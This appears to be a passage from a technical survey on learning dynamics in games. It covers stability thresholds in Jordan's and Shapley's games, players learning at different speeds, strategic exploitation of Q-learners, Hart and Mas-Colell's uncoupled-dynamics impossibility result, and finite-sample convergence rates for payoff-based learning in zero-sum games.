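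The cause is delay. If player 1 leans towards heads, player 3 starts to lean towards tails, and then player 2 does. Player 1 has a reason to turn back only after that, when she has already gone too far. In ordinary matching pennies the correction passes through only one other player, and deviations shrink at every temperature. In a ring of n players where only the last wants to differ, the threshold is cos(π/n)/2, which is 0.35 for four players and never exceeds 0.5.

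In Shapley's game, two players each have three actions. A player gets 1 if her opponent's action is one higher than her own, counting action 1 as one higher than action 3, and 0 otherwise. Near even mixing, her smooth best response multiplies her opponent's deviation from even mixing by 1/(3τ) and shifts it down by one action. Three shifts restore the original deviation, so each shift acts on a rotating deviation like multiplication by ω, a complex cube root of 1. The growth rates are −1 ± ω/(3τ), and their largest real part is 1/(6τ) − 1, matching the earlier formula for rock–scissors–paper. Even mixing is unstable when τ is below 1/6, and the deviations that grow are those in which the two players deviate in opposite directions.

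Switching all players to the same alternative rule does not help. Individual Q-learning, the simple averaging rule and the penalised strategy equation have the same thresholds in both games.

Benaïm and Hirsch studied Jordan's game under smooth fictitious play. With logit choice, the players' past frequencies converge to even mixing with probability 1 when τ is above 1/4. When τ is below 1/4, they instead approach one of a finite number of cycles with probability 1. The proof relabels player 2's actions so that every player wants to differ from the next. All solutions then approach a two-dimensional surface, where nothing more complicated than a cycle can occur.

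One can compute such a cycle exactly in the limit as τ goes to zero. Each player's frequency of heads swings between 0.19 and 0.81, and each cycle takes about 2.9 units of time. With step sizes of 1/n, the total number of rounds played grows about 18-fold with each cycle.

S. Cowan showed in a 1992 thesis, cited by Leslie and Collins, that a stable cycle appears around the Nash distribution of Shapley's game as the temperature falls. Leslie and Collins show that the two-timescales algorithm, a payoff-only learning rule, converges to the unstable Nash distribution with probability less than 1, because play may get caught in the cycle.

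Having three players does not by itself cause the problem. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that smooth fictitious play converges with probability 1 in three-player coordination games where each player has two actions, if there are at most countably many Nash distributions. In these games, the players' influences reinforce one another.

### Larger groups

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) shows that Q-learners on a network approach a unique Nash distribution if their temperatures are high enough, meaning that they explore enough. How much exploration they need depends on which players affect each other, not on the total number of players. In the 15-player simulations of an earlier paper, *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), enough exploration led to convergence from all starting points, but a network version of Shapley's game needed significantly more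 of it than the network Sato game, which is based on rock–scissors–paper.

Two simple cases show how much the structure can matter. In both, each player chooses one action, plays it against all her neighbours and adds up the payoffs. The table gives the temperature below which uniform mixing becomes unstable.

| Network of 15 players | Matching game | Shapley's game |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.00 | 0.33 |
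| Star (one player linked to all the others) | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| Every pair linked | 7.00 | 0.17 |

In the matching game, deviations grow when neighbours lean the same way, so adding links makes evenly mixed play less stable, whereas in Shapley's game they grow when neighbours lean in opposite directions. In a star network, the centre can lean the opposite way from everyone else. If every pair is linked, most pairs cannot be opposed and their influences largely cancel, so the threshold stays at its two-player value of 1/6 for any number of players.

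Instability also has different consequences in the two games. The matching game on a network is a potential game, so players who move away from even mixing still reach a Nash distribution, usually one where they coordinate better. High exploration would prevent this better coordination.

### Giving each player her own speed

In the many-timescales algorithm of Leslie and Collins, players learn action values and move towards their smooth best responses as in the two-timescales algorithm, but each player has her own strategy step:

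πᵢ ← (1 − λᵢ)πᵢ + λᵢβᵢ(Qᵢ).

The ratio of each player's strategy step to that of any faster player must tend to zero, and all the strategy steps must become small relative to the value steps.

The analysis starts with the fastest player, N. In the time she needs to adjust, the others barely move, so her strategy converges to her smooth best response to theirs. Player N − 1 is so much slower that player N has always, in effect, already replied to her. She therefore adjusts to the strategies of the slower players and to player N's replies. Repeating this argument for each player in turn leaves a single equation for the slowest one,

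dπ₁/dt = β₁(B(π₁)) − π₁,

where B(π₁) lists the strategies that the others eventually adopt if player 1 stays at π₁.

B must be well defined for this to work. Leslie and Collins assume that each player between the slowest and the fastest has a single strategy that attracts all solutions of her equation, given the slower players' strategies and the faster players' replies. This strategy must not change too sharply when the slower players change theirs. The fastest player meets the condition automatically because her smooth best response is unique.

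In Jordan's game the condition holds for any ordering of the players. Suppose τ = 0.1 and player 1, the slowest, plays heads with probability 0.55. Player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, then plays heads with probability 0.27. Player 2, who wants to match player 3, plays heads with probability about 0.01, so player 1's smooth best response is to play tails almost always. Whichever side player 1 favors, the others' replies push her back toward one half. This correction no longer comes late, because the faster players complete their replies before she has moved appreciably. Her strategy therefore converges to one half at every temperature, and the others' strategies then converge as well.

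Two-player games have no intermediate player, so the condition always holds. In Shapley's game, the slow player's strategy moves in a plane because her three probabilities sum to 1. Leslie and Collins calculate that under her equation any small area shrinks at a rate of at least 2. This rules out cycles, as in the earlier argument about shrinking volume. Every solution therefore converges to the only rest point, and the players reach the Nash distribution with probability 1.

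They also prove convergence in two-player zero-sum and partnership games. In a zero-sum game, the slow player's updates increase the function r₁(π₁, β₂(π₁)) + τv₁(π₁) − τv₂(β₂(π₁)), which is her payoff plus her smoothing term minus the fast player's, after the fast player has replied. In a partnership game, the last term is added instead of subtracted.

In partnership games with more players, the condition can fail. Suppose player 1 is the slowest and players 2 and 3 play the matching game between themselves. At temperatures below 0.5, they have three Nash distributions for any strategy of player 1. Two of these attract solutions, so player 1's strategy does not determine their strategies. The proof does not cover this case, but play may still converge. If the speeds differ only by constant factors, the function L still rises and play still converges.

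### How different the speeds must be

In Jordan's game, constant speed differences are enough if they are large. Let players 1, 2 and 3 adjust their strategies at speeds c₁, c₂ and c₃, with accurate values. Linearising the equations shows that even mixing is stable when

(c₁ + c₂ + c₃)(1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + 1/c₃) > 1 + 1/(2τ)³.

With equal speeds the left-hand side is 9, which gives the threshold of 1/4. At τ = 0.1 the left-hand side must exceed 126. This happens if each player is just over ten times as fast as the next slower one, or if one player is about 60 times faster or slower than the other two. It doesn't matter which player has which speed. In Shapley's game at τ = 0.1, one player has to be about 12 times as fast as the other.

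Leslie and Collins let the ratios between players' learning speeds grow without limit, so no one needs to know the thresholds. But the growth can be slow. If the three players of Jordan's game use step sizes of n^(−1), n^(−0.85) and n^(−0.7) in round n, the ratio between successive speeds reaches ten only after about five million rounds.

The players must also have different speeds. Leslie and Collins suggest that each player draws an exponent ρ at random from a continuous distribution between 0.5 and 1 and uses steps of n^(−ρ). The probability that two players draw the same exponent is then zero, so they don't need to communicate to get different speeds. They can also choose different value steps, provided that each player learns her values faster than she changes her strategy. A player who doesn't is called "reckless".

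This makes convergence certain in the two difficult games but gives no useful bound on how long it takes. Suppose both players of Shapley's game draw their exponents uniformly. The exponents differ by one sixth on average, and with that difference the speed ratio reaches 12 after about three million rounds at τ = 0.1. But there is a 19 per cent chance that they differ by less than 0.05, and the ratio then takes more than 10²¹ rounds to reach 12.

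Leslie and Collins (2005) also give individual Q-learners player-dependent learning rates and show that this version converges in some games where the basic rule fails. When players mix almost evenly in the Jordan and Shapley games, the values follow the same linear equations as the strategies above, so the required speed ratios are the same. Leslie's simulation of Shapley's game, described earlier, agrees with this.

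### Mixed populations in zero-sum and potential games

Identical learners converge under several rules in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, so the question for these games is whether differences in the players' learning speeds or rules prevent convergence.

Differences in temperature or smoothing function do not prevent play from converging to a Nash distribution, in which each player has her own degree of randomness. Each player still moves towards the peak of her own concave function, and the Lyapunov functions of the smooth best response dynamics work with a separate τᵢ and vᵢ for every player. In Jordan's game, different temperatures can even help play converge, because stability depends on the geometric mean of the three temperatures. Two players with τ = 0.1 can settle at even mixing if the third has a temperature above about 1.6.

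Different speeds are also harmless in potential games, as with the unsynchronised updates of Algorithm 3. They require more care in zero-sum games, where the proof relies on the players' effects on each other cancelling. Sayin and Cetiner (2022), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proved that fictitious play still converges in two-player zero-sum games if the ratio of the players' step sizes has a non-zero limit.

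Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, extended this to smoothed choices and payoff-only learning. When the values are accurate, their proof comes down to the following. Let Gᵢ be the most player i could expect against her opponent's average strategy, including her own entropy term and subtracting her opponent's, minus what she gets at the Nash distribution on the same measure. It is zero at the Nash distribution and otherwise at least one player's G is positive. If player i learns at speed cᵢ, then

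dGᵢ/dt ≤ cᵢ(Hᵢ − Gᵢ),

where H₁ and H₂ are the players' current payoffs on this measure, again relative to the Nash distribution. They sum to zero. Dividing each G by its player's speed removes the unequal factors, and

d/dt (G₁/c₁ + G₂/c₂) ≤ −(G₁ + G₂).

The weighted sum therefore falls to zero.

Arslantas and colleagues also let the players differ in what they observe. With some fixed probability, a player sees her opponent's action and uses her knowledge of the payoffs to update all her values. Otherwise she updates like an individual Q-learner with capped steps. A player who always sees the action follows fictitious play or its smooth version. Any two of these rules converge when played against each other, even with different temperatures and step sizes, provided that the ratio of the step sizes has a finite, non-zero limit.

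The weighted averages of past actions converge. If a player has a positive temperature, her current strategy converges too. A player who always takes a plain best response can keep switching actions even though her averages converge. If the payoffs do not quite sum to zero, the theorem bounds the players' remaining errors in terms of the largest deviation from zero.

The theorem allows only a narrow mixture of rules. All members of the family have the same mean dynamics, apart from speed and temperature, because dividing by the choice probability makes a payoff-only learner's values move on average like those of a player who sees everything. The theorem does not cover the simple averaging rule or Erev–Roth reinforcement. In Donmez and Sayin's result for networks, described earlier, players can also observe different things, but they all have the same reference step size.

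In potential games, players can use rules with different mean dynamics because the change in L is the sum of their separate contributions. A player's contribution is non-negative if she moves towards her smooth best response or follows Coucheney and colleagues' penalised strategy equation. Suppose some players use the two-timescales algorithm, others use Algorithm 2 and the rest are individual Q-learners with capped steps. If they adjust their strategies at comparable speeds, L rises until all of them are at their smooth best responses. The simple averaging rule is again an exception, since its players can lower L while their values are wrong. In zero-sum games, the proofs for the two kinds of strategy equation use different Lyapunov functions, so the proofs cannot be combined in this way.

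Stochastic games are more sensitive to differences in speed. Each player has to estimate what future states are worth, and if the two players' estimates move at different speeds, the game they believe they are playing in each state is no longer zero-sum. Sayin and Cetiner prove convergence when the discount factor is below the product of two ratios, one comparing the players' step sizes for beliefs and the other their step sizes for estimated payoffs. If both ratios are one half, the proof requires a discount factor below 0.25. This condition is sufficient, but play may also converge at higher discount factors. An earlier paper, *Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (2011), lets players update payoff estimates and strategies together under different rules, but according to Arslantas and colleagues, its results cover only players who ignore future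 payoffs.

### Players who exploit a learner

All these players adapt to what they have experienced, but a player who knows how her opponent learns may do better by steering that opponent. In the coordination game from the section on penalties, player 1 gets her highest payoff, 3, if both choose A. If she always chooses A, a logit learner with a temperature of 0.2 ends up choosing A with probability 0.993, and player 1 earns 2.98 on average.

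A player's Stackelberg value is the most she can earn by committing to one strategy in this way when her opponent plays a best reply. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) examines whether she can earn more by changing her behaviour over time. If the learner's rule guarantees vanishing regret, she cannot earn more in constant-sum games or when the learner has only two actions. In some larger games she can earn more in every round against a mean-based learner, one who rarely chooses actions that have clearly done worse so far. Computing her best plan is a difficult control problem, and the paper leaves open whether the plan is computable.

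Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, study a strategic player who fully knows the game and the learner's rule. She sees every action, so she can reproduce the learner's values exactly and treat them as the state of a system that her actions control. With one strategic player, this is a Markov decision process, and she can plan by dynamic programming after dividing the possible values into a finite grid.

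The learners use the simple averaging rule with a constant step of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.01. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners cooperated about 95 per cent of the time. When a strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60 per cent and her normalised discounted payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205.

The learners cooperated because the temperature was very low, even though confessing always gives a higher payoff. With the payoffs used earlier in this report, suppose a learner values silence at 2 and confessing at 1, because her partner also confessed when she last tried it. She then confesses with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ per round, so she never discovers that confessing alone yields 3. In the Nash distribution, both players still confess almost always, but the learners would not reach it in any realistic time.

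A strategic player can exploit this outdated estimate. If she stays silent slightly more than half the time, the learner earns slightly more than 1 from silence and keeps preferring it. The strategic player then earns about 2.5 per round, compared with 2 when both are always silent.

Whether the learners suffer depends on the game. In a three-player game with common interests, replacing one of three Q-learners with a strategic player raised everyone's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. When the strategic player's interests opposed those of the two learners, each learner's payoff fell from 0.147 to 0.081. In a two-player zero-sum game with four actions per player, the strategic player earned 0.534, compared with 0.447 when she was a Q-learner.

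These figures come from approximate plans. Arslantas and colleagues give a bound on the error due to the grid, but with payoffs between 0 and 1 and the settings of the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the bound is about 177, while the total discounted payoff cannot exceed 5. The evidence that the plans are good therefore comes from the simulations, and one of these suggests some error. A strategic player averaged 0.500 against an opposed Q-learner, with a third player learning, and 0.509 when the opponent was strategic too. An exact plan should do at least as well against the Q-learner as against the strategic opponent.

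The experiments show that a convergence theorem for a group of learners does not protect a learner whose opponent has a different objective. They do not show how vulnerable learners with higher temperatures and shrinking steps would be.

### The limits of uncoupled learning

Learning at different speeds solves the two difficult games, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a broad class works in every game. In these rules, which they call uncoupled, a player's adjustment may depend on her own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Payoff-only learners have much less information than uncoupled rules allow.

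Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem concerns continuously differentiable, time-independent differential equations in which the current strategies alone determine how each player's strategy changes. It considers a family of games that each have a single Nash equilibrium, and the family includes all games sufficiently close to a particular one. No uncoupled rule makes every solution converge to the equilibrium, and small deviations from it shrink exponentially, in every game in the family. This holds even if the players use different rules.

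One of their proofs uses Jordan's game, relabelled so that each player wants to differ from the next. Player 3's payoffs determine how player 1 mixes at equilibrium, because player 1's mix has to make player 3 indifferent. For any probability y close to one half, a small change in player 3's payoffs gives a game where, at equilibrium, player 1 chooses her first action with probability y and the others mix evenly. Player 1's strategy must not change at that equilibrium. Her own payoffs are the same as in Jordan's game, so under an uncoupled rule her strategy must also not change at that point in Jordan's game.

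A small change in her own strategy therefore has no first-order effect on her speed. The same is true of the other players, so the diagonal entries of the linearised equations are all zero. The growth rates of small deviations add up to the sum of these entries, which is zero, so they cannot all be negative.

Uncoupled rules can still converge if the family contains only zero-sum or potential games, where a player's own payoffs carry information about the others'. Hart and Mas-Colell also point to uncoupled rules that reach correlated equilibria, in which players' actions may depend on one another. They also mention rules by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it. The theorem does not cover random rules or rules with additional memory. Hart and Mas-Colell took up the random case in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*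 (2006).

It also does not apply directly to Nash distributions. In Jordan's game, when a logit player's opponents mix evenly, her only smooth best response is to mix evenly too. If she leans towards heads, she moves back, whereas a rule aimed at exact equilibria would have to leave her where she is. The Jacobian of the smooth best response dynamics has diagonal entries of −1, and all deviations from even mixing shrink if τ is above 1/4.

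A similar argument still restricts rules designed to reach Nash distributions. Player 1's strategy must stay fixed whenever it is her smooth best response, because some nearby game with the same payoffs for her has its Nash distribution there. Near even mixing, her strategy must therefore follow the smooth best response dynamics up to a constant factor, her speed. The speed condition given above for Jordan's game then applies to any rule that meets Hart and Mas-Colell's other conditions. If all three players use the same rule, their speeds are equal, so any such rule fails below τ = 1/4.

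Players with different rules can meet the condition at any fixed temperature, but their speeds must differ more as the temperature falls. If each player learns faster than the next slower one by the same factor, that factor must be about 10 at τ = 0.1 and about 350 at τ = 0.01.

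## How fast play converges, and what happens as the randomness is lowered

A low temperature can also slow learning in games where convergence is certain. The classical theorems guarantee that play eventually approaches a Nash distribution, but they don't bound how many rounds this takes. Since 2023, several groups have proved such bounds for two-player zero-sum games, and the best nearly match the fastest rate any payoff-only rule can guarantee.

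### Why a more accurate target is slower to learn

Lowering the temperature τ brings the Nash distribution closer to a Nash equilibrium. It also makes players try inferior actions less often, so they learn the payoffs of those actions more slowly. Suppose a player has two actions whose payoffs differ by 1. Under logit choice, she plays the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), which is also her average loss per round.

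| Temperature τ | Probability of the worse action | Rounds needed to play it 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 840 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 5,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 2.2 million |

Halving τ squares the odds against the worse action. The player can't ignore that action, because it is worse only against her opponent's current strategy, and her opponent is still learning.

### An error bound for zero-sum games

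Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, measure error by the Nash gap, which is the amount player 1 could gain by switching to a best reply plus the amount player 2 could gain by doing the same. If player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.6 in matching pennies and player 2 mixes evenly, player 1 can gain nothing and player 2 can gain 0.2, so the Nash gap is 0.2.

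Their players make the same two updates as in the two-timescales algorithm, starting from uniform strategies and values of zero. The difference is that the strategy step is a fixed small fraction c of the value step α instead of a vanishing one. With payoffs between −1 and 1, at most m actions per player and a constant α, the expected Nash gap after K rounds is at most

3(1 − cα/2)^K + Cm^(3/2)α/c + 2τ ln m,

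where C is a numerical constant.

The first term is what remains of the initial error. It halves about every 1.4/(cα) rounds, where cα is the strategy step. The second term comes from the randomness of the payoffs. It is proportional to the step size and doesn't shrink as play goes on, so smaller steps reduce this term but make the first one shrink more slowly. The third term is the smoothing bias, which is the earlier bound of τ ln m on a logit player's loss, summed over the players. For two players with two actions each, it is 0.35 at τ = 0.25 and 0.14 at τ = 0.1, however long they play.

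If the step size in round k is instead proportional to 1/k, with suitable constants, the sum of the first two terms falls like 1/K. The players therefore need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the smoothing bias.

The later version, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measures distance to the Nash distribution by replacing the Nash gap with Hofbauer and Hopkins's function V, which includes the entropy terms and is zero only at the Nash distribution. This removes the smoothing bias, and V falls like 1/K. V is at least τ/2 times the squared distance between the players' strategies and the Nash distribution, so that distance shrinks like 1/√K.

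### The constant in front of 1/ε

The rate looks fast, but the constant depends very strongly on the temperature. The proof needs a lower bound on how often players try every action. With payoffs between −1 and 1, two values can differ by 2, so the bound is

ℓ = 1/((m − 1)exp(2/τ) + 1).

The fraction c must not exceed either τℓ³/32 or ℓτ³/(128m²). With two actions and τ = 0.25, ℓ is 0.00034 and c can be at most 3 × 10⁻¹³, so the value step must be more than three trillion times the strategy step. The ratio required in the earlier calculation for matching pennies at this temperature was only about 28.

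With these values and two actions, the 2024 bound for constant steps guarantees that the expected value of V falls to 0.1 after about 10¹⁸ rounds at τ = 0.5, 10²⁹ at τ = 0.25 and 10⁶¹ at τ = 0.1. These are upper limits for the worst game, and the comparison with matching pennies suggests that ordinary games need far fewer rounds. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error depends on K than for estimating how many rounds learning will take.

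### From a Nash distribution to a Nash equilibrium

At a fixed temperature, longer play cannot remove the smoothing bias. Players who want a Nash gap of at most ε must lower τ roughly in proportion to ε, and the "constant" then grows exponentially in 1/ε. Chen and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 ln m), so that the bias is half the permitted error. For ε = 0.1 and two actions, τ is 0.036 and ℓ is about 10⁻²⁴. Their bound on the number of rounds contains the seventh power of 1/ℓ and comes to about 10¹⁷³ before multiplying by an unspecified constant factor.

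The term 2τ ln m overstates the bias somewhat. With two actions whose payoffs differ by g, a logit player loses g/(1 + exp(g/τ)) on average, which is never more than 0.28τ. The Nash gap at a Nash distribution is therefore at most 0.56τ, compared with 1.39τ in the theorem. The smaller bound allows a higher temperature for the same accuracy, but the dependence on 1/ε remains exponential.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of exploration and make one change. Each player now moves towards a mixture that puts weight τ on the uniform distribution and 1 − τ on her smooth best response. Every action then keeps a probability of at least τ/m, instead of one that is exponentially small in 1/τ. With value step α and strategy step β, the new bound on the Nash gap is

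20√m K(1 − β)^K + 2mα/τ + 32m^(3/2)√α/τ^(3/2) + 40m³β/(ατ²) + 18mτ.

For every term to be at most of order ε, the last term requires τ to be of order ε. The third then requires α to be of order ε⁵, and the fourth requires β/α to be of order ε³, so β is of order ε⁸. The first term takes about 1/β rounds to become this small, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the number of rounds is of order ε⁻⁸. Halving the Nash gap therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds. For two actions and ε = 0.1, the best choice of step sizes and temperature in this bound gives about 10²⁷ rounds, which is much less than 10¹⁷³ but useless as a practical guarantee.

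*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) showed that players can avoid needing exponentially many rounds, even without extra exploration. The players also move gradually towards a logit response, but they divide each value update by the probability of the action played, as individual Q-learners do. The number of rounds needed is of order ε^(−(8+ν)) for any ν > 0, up to a logarithmic factor, though the constant grows as ν approaches zero.

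Two changes in the proof make this possible. The function V includes the entropy of the players' current strategies, which curves more sharply as a probability approaches zero. Faizal and colleagues omit this term and sum only each player's largest possible entropy-adjusted payoff. The new function's curvature is at most m²/τ, even when a probability is close to zero.

The players start from uniform strategies, so each of a player's m actions starts with probability 1/m. A strategy step of β multiplies a probability by at least 1 − β, so after k rounds it is still at least (1 − β)^k/m. The initial error shrinks at a similar speed. By the time it has fallen to ε, the probabilities can have fallen only to some power of ε, which is far larger than the logit floor. This guarantee applies at the end of a run of the planned length. If the players continued with the same steps, rare actions could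 become much rarer.

Faizal and colleagues also analyse players who know the payoffs and see each other's mixed strategies. These players need only about ε⁻² rounds, so in these bounds, players without that information spend most of their rounds learning the payoffs by playing.

### Lowering the temperature during play

Players who don't want to choose a final accuracy in advance can lower the temperature as they go. *Generalised weakened fictitious play* (Leslie and Collins, 2006) gives conditions under which this leads to an exact Nash equilibrium. Strategies, or beliefs about strategies, must move by small steps towards replies that are within εₙ of the best one. The step sizes and εₙ must both go to zero, the step sizes must have an infinite sum, and any noise must average out. The process then converges to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, potential games, and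 generic games where one player has two actions and the other has any number.

Smooth fictitious play fits this description if its temperature goes to zero, at any rate. Its players can calculate an action's payoff without trying it. Their beliefs converge, but these are averages of past actions, so current play may keep switching.

Payoff-only learners have to lower the temperature slowly enough to keep trying everything. In Leslie and Collins's actor–critic rule, player i moves her strategy towards her logit response at temperature

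τₙ = (largest action value − smallest action value)/(ρ ln n).

Under this response, the probability of the lowest-valued action in round n is n^(−ρ) times that of the highest-valued action. With m actions, each has probability at least 1/(mn^ρ).

The strategy step shrinks like n^(−a), and the value step at the k-th play of an action shrinks like k^(−b), with 0.5 < b < a ≤ 1. In addition, ρ must be smaller than a − b. If a player chooses an action about once every n^ρ rounds, her opponent's strategy can move by about n^(ρ−a) between two plays of it. Her value step is at least of order n^(−b), so it outpaces this movement only if ρ < a − b. Under these conditions the values become accurate, and the strategies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1 in the three classes of games.

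With only two actions, the temperature τₙ is proportional to the difference between their values, so the better action's share of the response is n^ρ/(1 + n^ρ) whether the difference is large or small. The response therefore jumps whenever the ranking changes, with no smoothing from the temperature. The strategy can still settle at a mixed equilibrium because it moves only a small step each round and so averages over many jumps.

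Leslie and Collins simulated ten million rounds of a rescaled zero-sum game in which the players' equilibrium probabilities for their first actions are two thirds and one third. The strategies spiralled in towards the equilibrium. The simulation used ρ = 0.1, and at that value the response still gives the worse action a probability of 17 per cent after ten million rounds. This probability would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ rounds to fall to 1.8 per cent, the level that logit choice gives at τ = 0.25 and a payoff gap of 1. It falls faster with a larger ρ, but ρ must stay below 0.5. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

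In *Reinforcement learning with restrictions on the action set*, Mario Bravo and Mathieu Faure study two players who learn only from their own payoffs and lower the temperature as they play. At each stage, each player can choose only from a subset of their actions. The long-run frequencies of play converge to the set of Nash equilibria in zero-sum games, potential games and games where one player has two actions.

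The restrictions make this conclusion necessarily weaker than Leslie and Collins's. A player who may use only two of rock, paper and scissors in a given round cannot mix evenly over all three in that round, though she can still play each a third of the time in the long run.

### When the current strategies must converge

The speed of convergence also depends on whether we measure the frequencies of past play or the current strategies. In a zero-sum game, many rules that limit a player's regret using only her own payoffs bring the average of her past strategies within about t^(−1/2) of equilibrium after t rounds, but her current strategy may keep circling. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2023) proved the first rate for convergence of the current strategies, called last-iterate convergence, when players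 see only their own payoffs. Their rate gives a Nash gap of about t^(−1/8).

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) showed that no payoff-only rule can guarantee convergence faster than t^(−1/4). The proof uses a family of 2×2 games in which player 1 tries to avoid a loss that player 2 tries to cause. The table gives the probability that player 1 loses 1.

| | Player 2's first action | Player 2's second action |
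|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first action | 2/3 − s | 1/3 + s |
| Player 1's second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player 2 mixes evenly in equilibrium, whatever s is. Player 1 should choose her first action with probability 1/(2 − 6s), which is 0.59 if s = 0.05 and 0.43 if s = −0.05, so she has to find out the sign of s.

If player 2 chooses the first action with probability 1/2 + δ, player 1's first action loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δs and her second loses with probability 1/2 − δ/3. When δ is zero, both actions lose half the time and nothing she observes depends on s, so player 1 cannot learn her own equilibrium strategy while player 2 is playing at equilibrium.

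More generally, each round gives her information of order (δs)², and she needs a total of about 1 to tell the two cases apart. Suppose the Nash gap has to shrink like t^(−r). Then δ must shrink at least that fast, and by round T she has to detect an s of order T^(−r). The information over T rounds is at most of order

T × T^(−2r) × T^(−2r) = T^(1−4r),

which is enough only if r is at most 1/4. If only the averages have to converge, player 2 can keep δ large in individual rounds. The total is then of order Ts², so player 1 can detect an s as small as T^(−1/2).

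The t^(−1/4) limit applies to the root-mean-square Nash gap. The limit for the expected gap is t^(−1/3), because players can occasionally experiment with strategies far from equilibrium. These rare experiments yield a lot of information and add less to the expected gap than to the root-mean-square gap.

Fiegel and colleagues also gave two rules that reach the t^(−1/4) rate. One requires the players to share a random number that determines when they explore, and the other requires them to know in advance how many rounds they will play. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that needs neither. With high probability, its Nash gap stays below a multiple of t^(−1/4) in every round, up to a logarithmic factor.

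The log-barrier is the Burg penalty discussed earlier. Let x(a) be a player's probability of action a, and let L(a) be her loss divided by x(a) for the action she played and zero for the others. The rule of Fiegel and colleagues amounts to

1/x(a) ← (1 − ητ)/x(a) + ηL(a) + constant,

where the constant makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The step η falls like t^(−3/4), and the temperature τ falls like t^(−1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor.

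In terms of scores, this is Algorithm 1 of Coucheney and colleagues with the Burg penalty, except that the discount rate falls instead of staying fixed. Volatile estimates prevented a proof for payoff-only players in that paper, but they do little harm under the Burg penalty. If an action with probability x brings a loss of 1, the reciprocal 1/x rises by η/x. Before the constant is added, the probability therefore falls by a fraction of only about η, however small x is. The new proof covers zero-sum games, whereas Coucheney and colleagues studied potential games.

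Because the Burg penalty keeps inferior actions in use at low temperatures, the temperature τ can also fall much faster than under logit choice. A rough calculation shows why t^(−1/4) is a good rate. After t rounds, a player's payoff estimates have errors of order t^(−1/2). Near a mixed equilibrium, her response magnifies these errors by a factor of 1/τ. The Nash gap is then of order τ + t^(−1/2)/τ, which is smallest when τ is of order t^(−1/4).

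The next table converts the results into numbers of rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result for two-player zero-sum games | Rounds for a Nash gap of ε |
|---|---|
| Average strategies, own payoffs only | ε⁻² |
| Current strategies, players know the payoffs and see each other's strategies (Faizal and colleagues) | ε⁻² |
| Current strategies, own payoffs, logit response with exploration (Chen and colleagues) | ε⁻⁸ |
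| Current strategies, own payoffs, first last-iterate rate (Cai and colleagues) | ε⁻⁸ |
| Current strategies, own payoffs, Burg penalty (Fiegel and colleagues) | ε⁻⁴ |
| Lower limit for current strategies and own payoffs, root-mean-square gap (Fiegel and colleagues) | ε⁻⁴ |

Fiegel and colleagues do not compute the constants for the Burg rule. They say the theoretical values would be high but conjecture that reasonable values would work in practice.

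The lower limit depends on player 1 not seeing her opponent's actions. If she saw them, she could estimate each entry of the payoff table separately, and the gap could shrink like t^(−1/2). *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives a rule for this case that is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, in both the size of the game and the number of rounds.

The argument also depends on the equilibrium being mixed, because player 2's mixing hides s. At a strict equilibrium, every other action is worse by a fixed amount, and players can stop using those actions altogether. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions*, show that players can then reach the equilibrium exactly, in a finite number of steps. But this result requires estimates of every action's payoff with bounded variance. When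 a learner sees only her own payoffs and divides them by her choice probabilities, the variance is no longer bounded as an action becomes rare.
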